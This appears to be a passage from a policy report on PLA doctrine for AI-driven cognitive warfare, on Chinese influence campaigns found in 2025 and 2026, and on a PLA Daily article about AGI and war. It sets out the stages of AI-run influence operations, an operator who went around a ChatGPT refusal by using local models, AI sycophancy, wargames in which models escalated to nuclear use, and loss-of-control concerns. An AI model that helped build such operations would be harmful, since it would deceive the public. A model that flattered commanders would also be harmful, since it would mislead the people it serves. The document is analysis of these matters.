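PLA theorists who use the term divide war into a physical, an information and a cognitive domain. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) summarizes the PLA's view of the cognitive domain as the emotions, perceptions, beliefs, values and reasoning that shape decisions. For example, sinking a supply ship is physical, jamming its radio is informational, and convincing the crew's families that their navy is hiding its losses is cognitive.

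In the mid-2000s the PLA grouped its efforts to demoralize opponents as the "Three Warfares": psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. Cognitive-domain operations became its main concept for online influence in the late 2010s. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024), a RAND researcher's testimony to a US congressional commission, describes them as an update of the Three Warfares for the age of AI.

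PLA writers now want to use data about a particular group or person to tailor messages to them, whereas older propaganda mostly sent everyone the same leaflet or broadcast. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), a Japanese colonel's study of about 370 *PLA Daily* articles on military theory from 2023, found PLA writers comparing information to ammunition and their targeting methods to online advertising. Some theorists also write of "command of cognition" (制认知权), likening control of people's minds to a navy's control of the sea.

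Cognitive-domain operations cover more than persuasion. PLA authors discuss "reading", "controlling", "resembling" and "strengthening" the brain. "Resembling" means designing computers modeled on the brain, and "strengthening" means improving their own soldiers' thinking. A paper on brain-like computing can therefore count as work on cognitive operations, so a large number of papers in this category is weak evidence of plans to manipulate foreigners.

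The concept is also not fully official. As of early 2024, the PLA's dictionary of military terms didn't define it, because the latest edition dated from 2011. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* mentions the cognitive domain in its definition of joint operations but omits it from its list of new domains of war, which has space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence. A group of PLA researchers considers cognition the new focus of war, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga says the PLA as a whole had not adopted this view.

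He traces the PLA's interest to fear for the Party's rule. The Arab Spring, in which protesters used social media to organize against authoritarian governments, convinced Chinese officials that foreign information could threaten them too. PLA articles on influence therefore often begin with what the United States is supposedly doing to China, and some then call for China to do the same.

### An operation step by step

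The most developed Chinese design for influence operations run largely by AI comes from Li Bicheng, who spent his career at PLA research institutions before becoming a professor at Huaqiao University. He still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA funding. *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, a book-length 2024 RAND study by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, examines his plan. Li had begun designing a system to create and distribute false content by 2016, years before language models could write convincing posts.

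A cognitive-domain operation starts by profiling an audience. In 2021, researchers from the National University of Defense Technology and the PLA's Strategic Support Force collected posts by 21 prominent American politicians and trained several models to infer political leanings from them. They then used the models to sort 20 senators and governors into four factions. The best performer was BERT, an early language model that the researchers had trained further for this one task, making it a specialized tool. The researchers checked the results against the opinions of intelligence analysts, which is a weak test because the analysts could not be certain of the right answers either.

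The PLA has since turned to general-purpose models for this step. In one of the 2023 and 2024 requests to suppliers that Probasco and colleagues studied, it sought a system powered by a large language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse targets in depth. A classifier like the one from 2021 can only sort people into categories its designers chose, while a language model can also summarize a person's worries from their posts, though it may invent some of them.

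The next step is producing content. In 2019, Li and a co-author from Base 311, the only PLA unit known to specialize in influence operations, complained that the PLA's posts were mechanical and did not vary by personality, occupation or age, so platforms easily identified and deleted them. A general-purpose language model solves much of this problem, because an operator can ask for the same argument in the voice of a retired teacher or a nurse. The operator can also ask for it in several languages, which matters because the PLA has long complained that it has too few people with good foreign-language skills.

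Image and video production relies more on specialized generators. One PLA request describes an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library, replace faces and heads in existing videos, and create synthetic scenes with speech. A face-swapping program is generative AI, like a chatbot, but it does only one job.

Operators then distribute the content through accounts they control. Much of this needs little AI. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, describes a Chinese commercial system called "Army Dog" that lets a manager assign tasks to human commentators, send them talking points, time their comments and track their work. A language model could do more by answering strangers who reply, which makes a fake account harder to recognize. It might also coordinate the accounts.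 In a simulation described in USC Information Sciences Institute's *USC study finds AI agents can autonomously coordinate propaganda campaigns*, AI agents that knew only who their teammates were amplified each other's posts and settled on the same talking points. However, the simulation included no real platform trying to remove the agents and no real people for them to persuade.

Finally, the operators measure the response and adjust. Specialized software can estimate whether comments are hostile or friendly and track a message from one group of users to the next. A language model can then rewrite the messages that failed. The PLA has asked for a platform that would map online communities and show how information spreads and public opinion changes, so that operators could rehearse a campaign.

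Measuring the effect is the weakest part of an influence operation. An operator can count likes and reposts, but some will come from the operation's own accounts, and a like doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind. In an air-defence battle, by contrast, radar shows whether the target is still flying. An influence operation that adjusts quickly to poor measurements may get better at producing likes without persuading more people.

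### What PLA authors say generative AI adds

PLA researchers started paying attention to ChatGPT around March 2023, a few months after its release. Most of the texts Beauchamp-Mustafaga surveyed discuss using it for tactics the PLA already knew, such as fake grassroots support. Zhou Zhongyuan and two co-authors, in a journal on military command systems, expected bots with their own personalities and political positions to hold long conversations with other users. They thought such bots would be more influential and better hidden than human commentators.

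Chen Changxiao and co-authors proposed that a model could build a "user portrait" from someone's data and write for that person's preferences, which they called a "precision cognitive attack". They also expected ChatGPT to reduce the resources needed to divide a society by confining small groups to information cocoons, where members hear only views like their own. Zhang Guangsheng described the forging of political leaders' faces, voices and emotions as part of a general trend in hybrid warfare.

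PLA writers also worry that ChatGPT itself spreads Western values to its users without their noticing. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA text calling for China to do this with its own models, but he points out that Chinese models will tend to follow the Party line anyway because the law requires developers to censor them. Such influence would avoid the problem of distribution, since users would come to the model themselves, but it would be slow and hard for a state to direct at a particular crisis.

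The writers also see limits in generative AI. Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, wrote in 2023 that people should neither underestimate nor overestimate it, and mentioned poor training data and lack of transparency among its problems. According to another *PLA Daily* article, models struggle with puns and historical allusions and make things up. In April 2023, Zhou's group estimated that Chinese companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT and the military industry further back, but that estimate is now badly out of date.

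In February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations, but the requests for deepfakes and language-model profiling show that parts of it wanted to. Wang and colleagues' survey of PLA journals up to mid-2025 concentrated on kill chains and logistics, though it also lists cognitive warfare as something the PLA might do more of as better AI becomes available.

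### Documented operations in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed account of a Chinese supplier comes from leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which *The New York Times* reported on in August 2025. Ohlberg's study of the firm and its competitors shows that their commercial market grew out of domestic censorship and opinion monitoring. GoLaxy says that DeepSeek's models have made its monitoring more effective, and it was experimenting with software that automatically writes and spreads comments, reposts and likes. It lists military and security bodies among its clients, and an internal analysis described "intelligent propaganda" as a new model for future military operations.

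The accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage, though, and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Ohlberg concludes that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing and that most products depend on human operators. The documents are much better evidence of what the company wanted to sell than of what it achieved.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited status reports on "cyber special operations". These covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on the operators' own computers. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but a later status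 report suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

That report claimed the operators had launched several hashtags, including one that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found only a small number of uses of this hashtag, on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The operators said contacting targets directly worked better, and their methods also included forging documents and impersonating American officials. They were reporting to their superiors, so they had reasons to make their work sound successful.

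OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more campaigns. One, probably run by a private company with provincial government clients, used ChatGPT to write comments in which supposed Americans blamed data centres for high electricity bills. The operators also asked for comic strips based on real local news, and for code to automate logging in to several platforms. The other campaign produced cartoons and comments against US tariffs and technology policy. Its operators told the model to draw only President Trump and to leave out Xi Jinping.

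Neither campaign seems to have moved opinion. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category One on the Breakout Scale, which rates the spread of an influence operation from 1 to 6, meaning it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a wider public. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. Accounts connected to the tariff campaign targeted OpenAI, and the company has an interest in presenting critics of data centres as exposed to foreign manipulation, but its low rating runs against that interest.

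A Russian case in the February report helps explain the poor results. The operators generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six appeared on different X accounts. One got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and another got 57 from an account with 827. A thousand accounts of the smaller size, at 57 views each, would have totaled 57,000 views, well under half of what the large account got. Language models make posts easy to write, but an operation still has to build, buy or borrow an audience.

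Large follower numbers don't guarantee influence either. *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, 2023) cites a Meta report that more than half a million Facebook users followed at least one account in an earlier Chinese network, yet the network's real-world results were marginal. In 2023 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute did find a pro-China YouTube campaign with AI voiceovers that had attracted an unusually large audience. But Taiwanese officials said that AI-voiced videos against President Tsai Ing-wen before the January 2024 election had gained little traction.

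Researchers are also more likely to catch clumsy operations than skilful ones, and OpenAI can observe only what people do with its own products. None of the operators in these 2025 and 2026 cases could be identified as a PLA unit. The cases are therefore a fair test of the techniques that PLA authors recommend, but not of what the PLA itself could do in a war, when it might use stolen documents, hacked broadcasters and accounts it had left dormant for years.

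### Could controlling perception win a war?

PLA theorists who give the cognitive domain priority have a reasonable starting point. Most wars end when one side decides to stop fighting, before either has been destroyed. If attacks on an enemy's networks and headquarters are meant to produce that decision, a force that could produce it directly would avoid most of the fighting. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA sees AI-enabled psychological warfare as a "decisive means" of reaching political goals without open conflict. Apart from accelerating the kill chain, Chinese military writers see such large potential in few other uses of AI.

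Surrender is a decision, but that doesn't mean messages can cause it. A government deciding whether to surrender also considers how much ammunition it has, whether allies are coming and what occupation would mean, and propaganda changes none of these facts. Takagi compares the doctrine to the theories of Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist who argued in the 1920s that bombing cities could break a nation's will by itself. No country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. Propaganda also meets defenses online, where platforms remove networks and governments publish corrections.

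The comparison isn't exact, since bombing also made people angry at the bomber, while a successful influence operation hides who is behind it. A closer test came in 2022, when Ukrainian soldiers kept fighting after a fake video showed President Zelensky telling them to surrender. The video was crude, and a modern one would look much better, but soldiers can still check an order with their commanders, and Zelensky could appear on camera himself to deny it.

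The weaker version of the claim is much easier to believe. In a Taiwan crisis, it might be enough for Beijing to delay an American decision by a few days or make officers doubt an authentic order, without persuading the whole island to give up. Probasco and colleagues describe Beijing combining air and naval drills with messages about the futility of resistance, so that the ships make the message credible. Shaping perceptions matters here because it adds to military force, and an army that relied on it alone would be taking a very large risk. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024), an American survey of PLA-affiliated writing, warns that PLA doctrine is often well ahead of the PLA's capabilities.

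### Why general-purpose models matter most here

Conversation is more open-ended than recognizing a ship. A fake account may have to discuss football, rent and an election in one afternoon, and nobody can write a separate program for each subject. General-purpose models also start with an advantage because they have already learned from enormous amounts of ordinary human writing. Mistakes do less harm as well, since a strange comment on X gets ignored or deleted, while a missile fired at the wrong ship can sink a tanker.

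*The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga et al., 2023) argues that generative AI's biggest effect is to make the messenger more plausible. A false claim is only somewhat better when a model writes it, but thousands of accounts spreading the claim can now each have a believable life, with hobbies, family photographs and jokes.

None of this needs AGI. Marcellino and colleagues make their case while noting that the models of 2023 lacked human-like general intelligence, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged that even the first version of ChatGPT would be more than adequate for the PLA's basic needs. Cyber special operations already run on models that anyone can download. If one country reached AGI first, its rivals would still have these tools, and a more capable model would not by itself give an account with 827 followers a larger audience.

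In the PLA texts that Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes, the desired tools are chatbots, user portraits and bot networks, and none of the texts makes AGI a condition. The strongest version of the doctrine, in which one side wins almost without fighting, would probably need abilities such as finding arguments that persuade particular leaders, or working out how to build an audience without anyone noticing. A much more capable system might have those abilities.

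The Party also has a reason not to give AI systems wide freedom of action in influence work. Even covert Chinese operations usually have to stay within approved talking points, and Chinese experts have complained that ChatGPT named China as the origin of COVID-19. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks officials may avoid generative AI because they fear being punished for what it writes, or may spend time building politically reliable models that perform worse.

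## What PLA writers say about AGI and about machines in command

In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article that *PLA Daily* printed on 21 January 2025, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University consider what would happen to war if a machine matched the intelligence of the people commanding it. They raise the same worry about control as officials who fear punishment for what a chatbot writes, but they apply it to war as a whole. They mention AGI by name, which the leadership is not known to have done in any official text on military AI from 2019 to 2026.

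### The authors, the column and the translation

Rong and Hu both belong to the College of Joint Operations at the university, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission and trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu, who warned in 2023 against both overestimating and underestimating generative AI, held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order awarding him a military merit citation.

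The article appeared on page 7, in the Military Forum section, as part of the column "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare", which had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Like other signed articles, it had to stay within limits the editors accept. But the column regularly publishes theory, and an editor's note describes the article as an exploration of open questions.

The English text is an AI-assisted translation that the translator edited, footnoted and posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2026. The translator says an earlier partial translation on a blog contained errors. The footnotes give the Chinese for the most important terms, but arguments that depend on exact wording need some caution.

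The ambiguity of 通用人工智能 matters less here than elsewhere, because the article spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI". The editor's note also describes AGI as on a par with human intelligence. Even so, Rong and Hu later call large language models a representative form of AGI and describe AGI's rapid development in the present tense, as if it already existed. Their claims therefore refer sometimes to a future AI that equals humans and sometimes to existing large language models.

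### More than an enabling tool

Rong and Hu write that many people believe large models only make existing weapons smarter and staffs more efficient, and so cannot cause a military revolution. These people compare AI to cyberwarfare, for which many countries once had high expectations that now look somewhat exaggerated. This view treats AI as "enabling" (赋能), a term common in Beijing's digital economy policy and used again in the government's AI Plus plan of August 2025. Rong and Hu are therefore disagreeing with the way officials usually talk about AI.

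PLA writers expect AGI to react faster and know more than any person. More importantly, they think it would speed up science and technology in general. Autonomous weapons would all improve, and their speed and numbers would make attacks powerful and hard to defend against.

The claim about science is the strongest reason to expect a decisive gain from AGI in particular, yet Rong and Hu give it one sentence and no example. Better recognition software helps a force find ships, but a system that speeds up research could improve the software, sensors, missiles and materials all at once.

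Their other evidence is weaker. They list autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis, decision aids, training and logistics, and conclude that "enabling" understates AI's role. Most of these applications are specialized, and someone who regards AI as an enabling technology would already expect it to have many uses.

### Fewer mistakes and more reasons to strike first

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars happen because states misjudge each other's strength or will. Some scholars have speculated that war might become rare or disappear if AGI gave governments accurate estimates of both. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would prevent many miscalculations, but they point out that some wars have other causes. AGI is also opaque and unpredictable, and nobody has used it in war, so it would add an "artificial intelligence fog" to the ordinary fog of war.

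Better intelligence could make war more likely, because leaders who trust the machine's predictions may become overconfident and take desperate gambles. If AGI favours the attacker, attacking first becomes the best defence.

Suppose two countries have 100 missile launchers each. If a surprise attack can destroy only 10 of them, a country that waits still has 90 against 100, so it has little reason to strike first. If better targeting raises the number to 80, a country that waits may have to fight with 20 against 100. This can become dangerous even if neither government wants a war, because each knows that the other has made the same calculation.

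But the danger doesn't depend on AGI. In May 2020, a *PLA Daily* contributor described a fully automated battlefield where AI locks onto targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as fighting begins and quickly designs precise strikes. In this scenario, the opponent has so little time to respond that both sides are tempted to strike first. The temptation comes from speed and accuracy, which specialized systems might provide.

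In the same year the civilian scholars Jia and Wang expected current AI to leave nuclear stability intact. The difference between these views depends largely on whether AI can find hidden nuclear weapons. An enemy usually knows where missile silos are, but submarines and mobile launchers survive by hiding. If AI cannot find them, a country can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so it has much less reason to hurry. Rong and Hu do not discuss this possibility.

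They also expect AGI to spread, because it is easy to combine with weapons and, unlike nuclear, biological and chemical technology, has a low threshold for use. Countries that are behind may send immature AGI weapons into battle, and cheap equipment may start a new arms race, much as recent wars have led small and medium-sized states to buy drones in large quantities. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins. A technology that spreads easily gives its inventor only a short lead, although that could be enough to win if attack is as strong as they think.

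### Deterrence and loss of control

Rong and Hu argue that a weapon becomes the ultimate deterrent when it is too powerful to use, as with nuclear weapons under mutually assured destruction. They doubt that AGI would work the same way, because its speed, decisiveness and lack of empathy leave leaders little room to manoeuvre. Nobody can measure it well either, so governments may easily overestimate an enemy's AGI capabilities.

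The harder problem is who decides to fire. If a state keeps the decision in human hands, they argue, AGI will deter much less, presumably because an enemy could hope to act before anyone answers. If the state gives the decision to the machine, it entrusts life and death to something with no stake in either. The dilemma is real for weapons that must respond in seconds, but nuclear deterrence has avoided it because a country with submarines at sea can take hours to decide. Beijing had also already taken a position when Xi and President Biden agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should make decisions about nuclear use (The Star, *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, 2025).

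As evidence of the danger, Rong and Hu cite wargaming research "at Cornell University" in which large models launched nuclear attacks even when playing neutral countries. The translator traced this to a 2024 paper by researchers from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern University and a Hoover Institution wargaming group. Press reports had credited Cornell because it hosts the preprint server. Rong and Hu describe the finding accurately, as all five models in the study escalated and some used nuclear weapons from a neutral position. But the study tested general-purpose language models from 2024 or earlier in a simulation, so it offers little evidence about AGI.

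Rong and Hu discuss loss of control only briefly. They note that AGI might one day surpass people, and they cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who says he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They add that some research teams think humans may be unable to supervise a superintelligence. They say the matter deserves deep reflection but do not propose a safeguard or ask whether China should slow down. Even this brief discussion is unusual, since Wang and colleagues found little writing on loss of control in the PLA journals they surveyed.

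### The nature of war and the limits of theory

Rong and Hu ask whether a conflict fought entirely by autonomous machines would still be war. They also ask whether a much weaker side might have no chance to act, and whether a simulation might settle the outcome before the fighting. The idea of a war settled in simulation is worth taking seriously because one of them designed the PLA's wargaming system, but they do not claim that anyone can build such a simulation.

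They borrow their boldest passage from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that human civilization rests on language, so a machine that can tell stories could overturn it. In their account, AGI could form close relationships with people and change their perceptions. It could also fake battlefield conditions, spread deepfakes and shape opinion before a conflict begins. A country might then lose the will to fight without bloodshed. This idea has the same aim and the same weakness as cognitive-domain operations that use bot networks.

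They raise the possibility that AGI will abolish war as we know it, but reject it. They argue that the form of war may change, but its essence is to compel an enemy, and at its centre is "human nature", which they say is determined by culture, history, behaviour and values. Because AI cannot fully reproduce this, they say, people must keep control. One of their reasons is that somebody might misuse AI in a moment of passion, which the translator finds a strange argument for human control. It makes more sense if they mean control through an organization's rules and procedures, which exist partly to restrain individuals.

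AGI could also reread the classics of military theory and form its own views, some of them original. Rong and Hu think this might improve theory somewhat, but they argue that war is also practical and that AGI "fundamentally" cannot grasp practice. That is hard to reconcile with an AGI equal to human beings. A human lieutenant learns practice through exercises, mistakes and eventually combat. A machine equal to the lieutenant should be able to learn from recordings and exercises too, unless the obstacle is that it has no body and cannot die, which they don't argue.

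### Does the article show belief in a decisive AGI?

The article's conclusions can look like evidence that senior officers expect AGI to decide wars. Rong and Hu write that AGI will disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did, and that the PLA must treat it as a priority in future operations. They end by saying that the first tasks in the coming period are to learn to cooperate with AGI and to guard against an adversary's AGI "surprise strike". The Chinese word, 突袭, is a military term for a sudden attack, and the translator takes it literally, as an attack that uses AGI rather than an unexpected technical breakthrough.

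The translator concludes that people in the PLA were treating AGI as a profoundly abnormal technology by January 2025, and that it seems wrong to assume nobody at the highest levels in China is thinking strategically about AGI. The first claim is sound. The second depends on Hu's standing, which shows that leaders might listen to him but not that they agree with him. Xi honoured an officer with a long career, much of it in wargaming, and the article is a small part of his work.

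The text better supports an exploratory reading. All five headings are questions, and many paragraphs end with more. Rong and Hu do not ask for money, a programme, an organization or a date. Their two closing tasks do not include building AGI before anyone else, though they want the PLA to study it deeply to avoid falling behind. They never describe the surprise strike, so readers cannot tell whether they fear drones, forged orders or something not yet invented. Two months earlier, a US congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. That may explain why they worry about an adversary getting there first, but they don't mention it.

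In his afterword, the column's editor, Ye Chaoyang, cautions that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. Those who think AI has come 90 per cent of the way, he writes, find that it has barely covered 10. He expects whoever sees the potential of new technology clearly to gain an advantage. He also describes AI moving from specialized to 通用, but the Chinese term is ambiguous, so he may mean only general-purpose models rather than AGI.

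In the article, a senior theorist and a colleague are probably exploring a possibility they take seriously. There would be stronger evidence of official belief if AGI appeared in a directive, in instructions to the services, or in a request to suppliers that asked for more than today's models can do.

### PLA texts before and after

The translator found no later work that developed the article's treatment of AGI as a force that could escape control or upset deterrence. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models, buying equipment and connecting AI to command networks.

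The *PLA Daily* articles of late 2026 fit this description. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* ("Grasping the timing and trend of military intelligentization"), of 24 October, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical progress, once it has military uses, changes the way armies fight, often against the commander's will. It applies this to "intelligent technologies represented by AI", a phrase broad enough to include everything from ship recognition to chatbots. On 5 November a contributor wrote in *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A close look at uncertainty in intelligentized command") that sensors and computing have made the battlefield more transparent, but that uncertainty remains in command, now hidden in every link of the chain. This is the same idea as Rong and Hu's AI fog, except that the later version does not depend on AGI. A week later Sheng and his co-authors set out their stages of development, also without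 AGI.

The May 2020 warning about automated war also appeared on page 7 in the Military Forum, nearly five years before Rong and Hu's article. PLA writers were therefore already discussing the fear that human supervision will fade and the pressure to strike first before ChatGPT existed. Rong and Hu added the ideas of AI that equals or surpasses its supervisors and AI that speeds up science.

The lack of a known follow-up is only moderate evidence. Lim's full-text search of *PLA Daily* found 2,513 articles in 2025 that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems, so foreign readers could easily miss one that discusses AGI in passing. Officers may also discuss it in classified journals. But if the leadership had made AGI central to its preparations, signs of this would probably have appeared in the unclassified press by now, as Xi's language about unmanned and intelligent forces has.

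### Keeping commanders in charge

On 31 December 2024, three weeks before it printed Rong and Hu's article, *PLA Daily* published an article on why AI cannot replace commanders. Reports usually give the date only as New Year's Eve, but The Star carried the *South China Morning Post*'s account on 2 January 2025. The contributor wanted machines to analyse data and suggest actions, and people to make the final decisions, and summed this up as "humans plan and AI executes".

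Zhang Long (2024) had already made a more political version of the case in *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*. The article appeared in the PLA Navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, in a series meant to teach sailors about intelligentized war, and the US Naval War College translated it. Zhang opposes both people who dismiss military AI and people who think it can do anything. He expects AI to "completely change" the human-centred model of control and decision-making, but insists that war remains "the politics of bloodshed" and that officers, soldiers and ordinary people determine its outcome.

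The objections to machine command differ in how long they are likely to last.

| Objection | Who makes it | Would much better AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays within preset algorithms and lacks originality | The New Year's Eve contributor | Probably |
| People cannot see how it reached its answer | The New Year's Eve contributor | Only if researchers learn to explain its reasoning |
| It cannot reflect on its own actions | The New Year's Eve contributor | Possibly |
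| It cannot grasp the practice of war | Rong and Hu | Yes, if it matched people at learning from experience |
| It cannot take responsibility | The New Year's Eve contributor; a 2025 article that Lim cites | No, unless law and custom changed |
| War serves politics, and people decide it | Zhang Long | No, because this is a claim about what war is for |

Progress in AI has already weakened the objection that machines lack originality, and it may weaken others. The argument from responsibility is stronger, because a court-martial cannot punish a program, no matter how capable it is. But that argument has a gap, because an officer can be responsible for a decision without really having made it, for instance by approving a machine-written plan of 200 strikes that nobody had time to read.

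For this reason, "humans plan and AI executes" allows more autonomy than it seems to. If a commander sets rules of engagement and lets batteries fire within them, the human has planned and the machines have executed, even if no person approved a single shot. According to Iida, some PLA authors go further and assume that "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become normal, with AI itself making command decisions in a way that complements human officers. Internetua reports that a group from Zhu Xiaoqian's university and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) called in *China Military Science* for stronger joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and make plans. The same journal published Zhu's case for automated decisions.

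The New Year's Eve article expressed the newspaper's usual position. Lim counted the *PLA Daily* articles that explicitly leave the final decision or responsibility for AI-enabled operations with a human commander, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of this rise is due to the newspaper writing more about AI, as such articles made up a little under 5 per cent of its AI coverage in 2018 and about 6 per cent in 2025. Lim identified the articles by keyword, so the counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain language, not how strongly anyone believes it.

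The same principle appears in officer training. NUDT researchers proposed rebuilding an AI course around unmanned combat scenarios, in which students might train a simulated group of drones to surround a valuable target. But they wrote that AI may only support decisions, and that people must keep command and make the final push of the button, according to *Trung Quốc dạy cách đưa AI vào kịch bản tác chiến*, a 2026 report in Vietnam's Tiền Phong. The course would also cover the legal and ethical limits of autonomous weapons and AI's weaknesses, including skewed data and vulnerability to cyberattack.

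China's defence ministry invokes human control to criticise the United States. On 11 March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to "technological runaway" and make the disaster in *The Terminator* real. The ministry's English text says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, while the Chinese text says only that people should take the lead in military uses of AI (由人主导). The Chinese wording would permit a weapon that acts alone within limits its commander has set. The English term "human control" can also mean many things, so neither version rules out much that PLA engineers want to build.

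### The Party's interest in human command

The Party has reasons both to want AI in command and to fear it. Political officers, who share authority with commanders in PLA units, are responsible for keeping the force loyal. That is simpler when orders pass through people whom the Party can promote, watch and arrest. The Party can't influence a machine through its career, but a machine also doesn't form factions or take bribes, and whoever controls its software might get obedience from it more reliably than from a general.

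PLA authors have begun to discuss what drones mean for political work, the PLA's term for indoctrination, morale and loyalty. Gertz's newspaper column *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare* describes a 30-page report on the subject, written in 2025 by Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng and translated for the US Army. Zhao and Zhang expect unmanned warfare to become a primary mode of combat. They want the Party to keep control over it and troops to put self-sacrifice ahead of self-preservation. Even when machines take most of the risks, drone operators near the front are targets, and the Party wants soldiers' loyalty whatever equipment they use.

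In Lim's sample, *PLA Daily* articles defend human command in operational language well over 20 times as often as in the language of Party control. They say a commander is necessary because a machine cannot be held responsible for the results. Rong and Hu likewise write about human control and human values and never mention the Party. Lim warns against concluding that politics is absent. Insisting on the commander's authority also protects professional officers from having that authority reduced by algorithms or political superiors.

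Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, expected the PLA's use of AI to differ from the American approach partly because of the PLA's strategic culture and organization. For example, American and Chinese officers can both say that a human must decide, but in the PLA that human also answers to a Party committee.

### Officers without combat experience

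China last fought a major war in 1979, and few serving officers have been in combat. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military listed commander proficiency among the PLA's significant weaknesses, according to DT Next's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield, Chinese military warns its forces*. AI could help, since a program can compare thousands of plans and store records of every exercise. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who studied PLA purchasing, argued in 2026 that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

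The purges have made the problem worse. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Lim considers them the last men at the top with substantial operational experience. By August the Central Military Commission, normally seven members, was down to Xi and a vice chairman who had spent his career in discipline inspection. Xi has asked for more military AI, and he has also removed many of the commanders the newspaper calls irreplaceable.

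Lim finds almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with AI. This is good evidence of the PLA's public position but weaker evidence of what Xi wants, because the newspaper could hardly print that the leadership distrusts its own generals.

In an April 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary, a contributor wrote that the American and Israeli campaign against Iran was the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from intelligence to planning and assessment, and called for faster integration. But a June article in the same newspaper warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Liu, a *South China Morning Post* reporter who covered both pieces, describes the warning in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*: a model may bend its assessment to fit a choice the commander has already made and ignore the alternatives.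 An experienced commander has some chance of noticing this, but a beginner may take the model's agreement as confirmation.

The "cold start" problem in NUDT's decision aid, which its developers call a "digital chief of staff", also affects beginners. The developers can probably fix it by giving new commanders a standard profile, but the officers who need the most help would then get the least personalized version. The Ukrainian outlet Focus reports that the developers trained the system for coastal operations and have not tested it in cities or mountains.

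Simulation cannot fully replace combat either. The Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia (FPRI 2025) argues that China's AI-driven exercises lack the chaos of real war, and that forces relying on algorithm-made tactics could fail if the United States and its allies did something unexpected. This is plausible for systems trained on a narrow set of scenarios, but less convincing as a permanent limit, because human officers without combat experience also learn from exercises, and a general-purpose model has at least been trained on accounts of many other armies' wars.

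Lim points out that targeting and submarine-tracking systems learn mostly from sensor data, which isn't distorted by a wish to please superiors. Systems that advise on readiness, logistics or personnel learn from officers' reports. The leadership warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025, so it knows that some of those reports are untrue. About 340 *PLA Daily* articles since 2018 discuss the quality of data for AI, but Lim found none that connects bad data to officers' fear of the purges. Officers may not have noticed the connection, or they may consider it unwise to publish.

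The PLA's data is therefore best for the narrow tasks that specialized systems already do well, and worst for the command judgement that inexperienced officers lack. A system that could replace that judgement would have to be much closer to AGI than a targeting program is. A leader who wanted machines to make up for weak commanders would have more reason than most to want AGI. Rong and Hu discuss both AGI and command, but never suggest using AGI in this way.

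## What surveys of PLA publications find

Rong and Hu's article filled one page of a newspaper that mentions AI thousands of times a year. To learn whether their interest in AGI is typical, foreign researchers have to read many Chinese texts and count the topics. Four surveys together cover October 2017 to July 2025 without a gap, but they draw on different kinds of publication, so differences between them may come from the sources rather than from changes in the PLA.

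### What PLA authors wanted from AI

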